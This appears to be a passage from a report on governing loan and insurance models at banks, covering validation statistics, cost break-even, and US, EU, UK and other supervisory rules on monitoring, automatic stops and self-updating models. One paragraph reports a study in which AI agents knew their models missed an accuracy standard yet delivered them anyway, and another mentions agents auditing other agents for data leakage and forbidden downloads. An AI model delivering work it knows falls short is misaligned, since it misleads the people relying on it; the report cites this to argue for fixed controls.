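The scoring system itself needed a lot of testing. Earlier versions passed all their own checks despite having nine serious defects. Because of one defect, the software never ran the scorecard it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. Another meant that a missing answer didn't count as a miss. Ahmadi Achachlouei found the defects in AI-assisted reviews. This is weak evidence that AI can help with such work, since nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

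### How many trials, and how many hours

Scripts with known behaviour can test the scoring but not an agent. A bank that tests a real agent needs to know how much a run of clean results proves. If an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, it gets through n independent cases without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

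Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 clean cases, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. An agent that makes a serious mistake in more than a fifth of its reviews could still have passed all 12. To bring the limit below 1%, the bank needs 299 clean cases, or 473 cases in total if the agent fails one. Near-identical versions of a case don't count separately, because an agent that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

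The same formula applies to the loan agent. Even if a top-tier agent made no errors in its 500 validation runs, its true error rate could be 0.6%, or 600 mistakes in 100,000 applications. Once the vendor changes the language model, the bank is using a different agent from the one it tested in those 500 runs.

The other calculation concerns cost. The agent has to save enough staff time to pay for itself:

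Hours needed per review = (set-up cost ÷ number of reviews + running cost per review) ÷ hourly staff cost

If an agent costs $100,000 to set up and $100 per review to run, and staff cost $150 an hour, then over 20 reviews it must save (5,000 + 100) ÷ 150 = 34 staff hours per review to break even. The figure is 67 hours with 10 reviews and 14 with 50, so an agent is much easier to justify at a large bank, which has more reviews to do.

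These are net hours. Suppose the agent saves a validator 50 hours of analysis and drafting, but the validator spends 12 hours checking its work and 6 rewriting it, and the model's owner spends 3 answering its questions. The net saving is 29 hours, and the bank still loses money. Ahmadi Achachlouei also requires the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the target, so an average saving of 40 hours with a plausible range of 30 to 50 wouldn't be enough.

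### Have real agents passed such a test?

Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent, and no one else appears to have published such a comparison for model validation. In the planned pilot, one agent would work through 24 cases from 12 independent families, and two validators would score its answers without knowing which set-up produced them. The pilot would show whether the method is practical, but it is too small to establish a 1% error rate or a financial benefit.

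The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), agents built mathematical models of physical systems and had to meet a set accuracy standard. The researchers examined the agents' reports from 40 runs that fell short. Some agents had missed or misjudged the comparison with the standard. At least as many had made the comparison, reported that the error was too large or the model's structure too limited, and delivered the model anyway. A fixed rule rejecting models with too large an error would have stopped many of these models, which supports keeping the deterministic workflow in control.

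*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes agents that audit other agents' scientific research to prevent leakage of test data and detect forbidden downloads. It attributes part of their success to a system that saves each step of the work and where it came from. In finance, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find errors in more than 900 financial documents, which is closer to checking a validation report than to validating a model.

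A bank could run its own comparison on models it has already reviewed. It would give the agent the developers' original submissions without the validators' findings, then count the real faults that the agent finds and the fixed tests miss. The bank would also have to include faults discovered only after launch. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the agent finds faults that its human reviewers missed.

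## What do supervisors require, and do they accept automated controls?

A bank that wants software to monitor, restrict or update its loan model has to satisfy supervisors as well as its own committees. US supervisors accept automated monitoring and automatic stops, and in November 2026 the OCC described several such controls for its examiners to consider. US supervisors have given much less guidance on software that changes a model by itself. The EU has the clearest rule on such software, but it won't apply to lenders until December 2027.

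### The rulebooks and their force

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026. The bulletin announcing it, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), is named after the US government's new term for AI. The OCC uses the term for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term doesn't imply a system more intelligent than people. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a person reviewed and approved the text.

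The framework has sixteen components under six headings, or pillars. For an agent that handles loan applications, an examiner might turn them into questions like these:

| Pillar | Possible question about the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which files may it open, and may it decline anyone? |
| Risk | What happens to an applicant if it misreads a payslip? |
| Control | What prevents it from exceeding its permissions? |
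| Oversight | Who watches it, and who answers for its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Can the bank keep lending if it switches the agent off? |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

The framework guides examiners and doesn't bind banks. According to Steptoe, the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, covering what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But Schroeder reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

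Most US banks answer mainly to state agencies, which supervise about 79% of all US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026 the agencies' joint body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published its own AI guide for examiners. It contains eight opening questions, a list of documents to request and a worksheet that sorts uses of AI into low, moderate and high risk, according to Mondaq. Each state decides how much of the guide to use, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. Some states have gone further. Michigan expects the firms it regulates to keep a written AI programme, and Connecticut's banking department plans to review firms' AI systems and governance, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated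 Financial Institutions* (2026).

Other countries differ in whom they cover and in how much force their rules have:

| Rules | Coverage | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Banks and insurers | Supervisory expectations from May 2027 |
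| Singapore: guidelines on AI risk | All financial institutions | Proposed in November 2025, with a 12-month transition once final |
| Euro area: the European Central Bank's guide to internal models | Capital models at large banks | The ECB's reading of binding capital law |
| EU: AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals, and life and health insurance pricing, among other uses | Binding law, with these duties due from 2 December 2027 |

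The AI Act classes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", with an exception for fraud detection. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check its training data, document it, build in logging and monitor it after launch. The firm that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it and assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own loan model has both sets of duties. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them by 16 months.

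### How often must a model be checked?

US guidance no longer sets a fixed interval for model reviews. Before SR 26-2 dropped the annual review for everyone, the OCC had relaxed its approach to community banks, which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets. In October 2025 it announced that it would not criticise a community bank solely for the frequency or scope of its model validation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* adds that this applies only if the bank's approach suits its risks.

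Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may adapt the frequency, scope and independence of its reviews for generative and agentic systems. Relevant factors include the harm an error could do, how quickly the system changes, and whether it relies on a model that a supplier keeps updating. An agent whose supplier replaces the language model every two months would therefore need far more frequent checks than a scorecard that stays the same for two years.

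This partly answers Kurshan and colleagues' complaint about periodic review. The OCC also recognises a role for real-time monitoring, which Morrison Foerster notes may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. If the loan agent makes a serious mistake in two of the 1,000 applications it handles each week, the bank would have to search for those two cases, for example by rechecking every file in which the agent's income figure differs sharply from the applicant's own.

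State examiners consider whether a firm keeps monitoring its systems as models, data and suppliers change. New York's financial regulator issued similar guidance on cybersecurity six days before the CSBS framework. Under both, firms should revisit their assessments when conditions change instead of relying on static reviews, according to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*.

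The UK and Canada link the depth and frequency of review to a model's risk rating. EU capital law is stricter, because a bank that uses its own estimates of default to calculate capital must review those estimates at least once a year. Suppose a US bank and a euro-area bank run the same loan model with the same daily monitoring, but only the euro-area bank also uses it to calculate capital. If the monitoring showed little change, the US bank could justify a full validation every two years, while the euro-area bank would still have to review its estimates every year.

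Supervisors treat monitoring and validation as separate duties, so a bank can't replace one with the other. Monitoring can still provide much of the evidence for a review, and it can show that a review should happen sooner.

### When does a self-updating model count as a new one?

A bank could send every version of a self-updating model through review, or it could get approval once for the update procedure and its limits. The AI Act allows something like the second approach. A high-risk system needs a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

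For the loan model, the documents might let the system shift everyone's log-odds once a quarter, after at least 2,000 new outcomes, by no more than 0.1 each time and 0.3 in total. A recalibration within those limits would not make it a new model. Adding data on rent payments would probably require another assessment, because nobody had planned or tested that change.

Without the limit on the total, even steps of 0.05 a month would move an applicant from 5.4% to 9.4% within a year, and the bank would turn them down.

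The EU approach is more lenient than it may sound, because for credit scoring the developer carries out the assessment itself. A bank that builds its own model would set the limits and then decide whether it had stayed within them. The Act does require developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later training, as can happen when a loan model learns only from the people it approved.

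The AI Act also gives banks a reason not to improve old models. Its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to systems that private firms are already using when the requirements take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A bank could avoid the requirements for years by leaving an outdated loan model unchanged.

Banks have much less freedom to change capital models. In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to an approved capital model, and it must notify the supervisor of smaller ones. This procedure would be hard to apply to a model that rebuilt itself overnight. In 2025 the ECB added a chapter on machine learning to its guide, and it expects a bank to show that better performance justifies the added complexity. A bank might struggle to show this for boosted trees on the consumer loans described earlier.

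SS1/23 explicitly covers models that recalibrate themselves, so UK banks may use them, subject to the bank's controls on changes and validation. In Canada, autonomy counts towards a model's risk rating, so a loan model that updated itself would probably face deeper and more frequent reviews than a fixed one. Singapore's proposal similarly takes account of how much a firm relies on an AI system and how much people are involved.

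US supervisors leave most of this question to the bank. The OCC suggests reassessing a use of AI before deployment and after a material change, but sets no numerical test of what is material. For agents, a material change need not involve the model. Steptoe's example is a change in an agent's authority. If the bank lets the loan agent send decision letters as well as draft them, the language model is the same, but a mistake now reaches the customer before anyone at the bank sees it.

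National Law Review reports that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank has the right to test, restrict or stop the supplier's system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that when a bank buys loan software that the supplier built on another company's language model, the bank remains accountable for the result even though it has no contract with that other company.

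### Which decisions need a person?

The OCC's central principle is that controls should grow with the possible consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that follows fixed rules but can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC doesn't list decisions that a person must make.

A governance controller that switches the loan model off at a fixed threshold can change the decisions for 1,000 applicants a week. By the OCC's reasoning, the bank should judge the controller by its power to change those decisions, even though it is probably not a model under SR 26-2 and the bank might otherwise list it as minor software.

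The OCC offers four illustrative risk tiers for applying the principle. According to Steptoe, the tiers depend on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance (where the system came from). Tier 4, the lowest-risk tier, covers systems that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances.

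Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2. An agent like TD's, which prepares mortgage files for a person to decide on, would presumably belong in Tier 2. That seems more sensible than the lowest tier, which Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would assign, because a wrong summary can easily mislead the person who reads it.

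The OCC doesn't set fixed controls for each tier. It doesn't prohibit automatic credit decisions, but it expects examiners to review them more closely. The loan model built with boosted trees still falls under SR 26-2, which doesn't require a person to approve each loan either.

Where a bank relies on a person, the OCC wants that reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or halt an action. Suppose the loan agent sends 140 recommended decisions a day to one officer, who then has less than three and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. In an earlier example, an officer could properly assess 25 applications a day, or one every 19 minutes. At that rate, the bank would need six officers. If it has only one, it should describe the decisions as automatic and design its other controls accordingly.

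A person who watches without approving each action must have a practical chance to intervene. This kind of oversight may work for a loan that the bank pays out two days after the decision, but it works badly for an agent that sends instant payments, because the money is gone before anyone can react. A hard limit on that agent's payments is more effective than a second person watching.

State examiners ask about similar controls on agents, which Mondaq lists as human checkpoints, permissions, logs, and the ability to reverse actions and shut the system down. Federal examiners were asking such questions before the OCC published its framework. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reports that in October 2026 they asked how banks limit their agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions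 and how the bank would stop an autonomous system.

EU law protects individuals more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A lender can rely on exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

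In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a loan officer approves whatever the score recommends. The court was applying data protection law and the OCC is concerned with bank safety, but both consider whether the person has any real influence on the decision.

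The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them, but it doesn't require a person to approve each loan. It also calls for those people to be aware of automation bias, though a similar warning made no difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

### Automatic stops and automatic changes

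The OCC accepts controls that act without waiting for a person. Greenberg Traurig lists rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches and tested fallbacks among the controls in the framework. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and a circuit breaker halts the agent when a measure crosses a threshold.

One reason for these controls is that a system can do harm while running without technical faults. The loan agent might answer every request within a second, without crashing or showing an error, yet record only half of some applicants' annual income. A monitor that checks only whether the software is running would not detect this. The bank needs a limit based on what the agent does, such as a rule that stops it if the average recorded income falls by more than a tenth in a day.

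After a fault, a bank may also need to remedy any harm to customers. The OCC suggests that the bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. If the loan agent handled 1,000 applications a week and misread one income in 50 for 13 weeks, the bank would have to find about 260 people. Complete logs make this manageable, but without them staff might have to reopen all 13,000 files.

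The framework also allows some use of AI to test AI. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC mentions testing in which one language model judges another's output, alongside deliberate attacks and independent challenge by people. Language models have known biases as judges, so a bank would be unwise to rely on their judgments alone.

Stopping or restricting a system fits easily within supervisors' requirements. Replacing it automatically is harder to reconcile with them, because the replacement may be a material change that calls for a new assessment. A bank can reduce the difficulty by assessing the fallback in advance, together with the conditions for switching to it. It can't assess a retrained model that doesn't exist yet, but it can assess the training procedure and set tests that each new version must pass.

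### Insurance supervisors

Rules for US insurers vary by state. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its own insurers. It asks an insurer to keep a written programme for its AI systems, covering governance, risk controls, internal audit and outside suppliers. The programme should include testing for drift. Unlike the actuarial standard, which addresses actuaries, the bulletin addresses the company.

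In 2026 a group of states began testing an evaluation tool to go with it. Its questionnaires cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which of its systems are high-risk and what data they rely on. Like the CSBS approach to banks, the tool starts by finding out where a firm uses AI, which is sensible when so many firms leave AI out of their model inventories.

In the EU, the rules depend on the type of insurance. If an insurer uses AI to assess risk or set prices for individuals' life or health cover, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. Car and home insurance pricing and ordinary claims handling are not on the high-risk list. For these uses, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025 to explain to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, including on data, records,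 fairness, explanations and human oversight. EIOPA's expectations vary with the risk of each use.

An insurer with one pricing platform for life and car cover could therefore have two sets of obligations for the same software. If the platform retrains itself, the life insurance side must check whether the developer planned for the change in the original assessment, while the car insurance side has no such test and must apply the general duty to manage risk. Documenting the permitted updates once, to the stricter standard, would probably be simpler.

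### Too vague or too weak?

Banks complain that they can't tell what supervisors will accept. In a letter to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, cited barriers created by unclear regulation. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agents, themselves.

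The complaint matters for automation because a bank can't drop its manual steps if it fears an examiner will still want the old committee papers. The OCC's framework now gives such a bank some support, since it names real-time monitoring and automatic stops. But the OCC calls the framework a living document and doesn't specify in it how much recalibration is too much or which reviews a bank may drop. A few worked examples of acceptable update limits would help without turning the guidance into a rulebook.

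Precise rules would also risk becoming outdated. A limit written for the language models of 2024 could easily have been useless by 2026. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) says regulators have signalled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but stresses that banks must still face the risks.

In May 2026, Orrick (2026) reported that the federal agencies still planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. The request had probably not appeared by mid-November, because Steptoe's account of the background to the OCC's framework covers the April guidance and the state framework but no such request. The FDIC has issued a separate request for information about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program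 as AI threats grow* reports that the agency asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. A bank that wanted to pilot a self-regulating loan model would also need an answer to that question.

Critics on the other side think supervisors have given up too much power. In an October 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed for growing AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The letter concerned cyber threats and came before the OCC's framework, but its argument also applies to model governance.

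Supervisors can still put strong pressure on firms informally. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that AI now comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. But discussion alone may not fix a fault, as Starling's response to the FCA's 2021 warning showed.

For automated controls, weak enforcement looks like a more serious problem than vague guidance. A bank can handle vague guidance by documenting its own limits and the reasons for them, and by keeping a person in charge of material changes. It has less reason to do so if examiners can't press it until harm occurs. Suppose a community bank sets its drift thresholds so high that they never trigger, and never tests them. The OCC won't criticise a community bank solely for the scope of its validation, so an examiner who spots the gap would have to show that it creates a wider problem, perhaps before any loans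 have defaulted.
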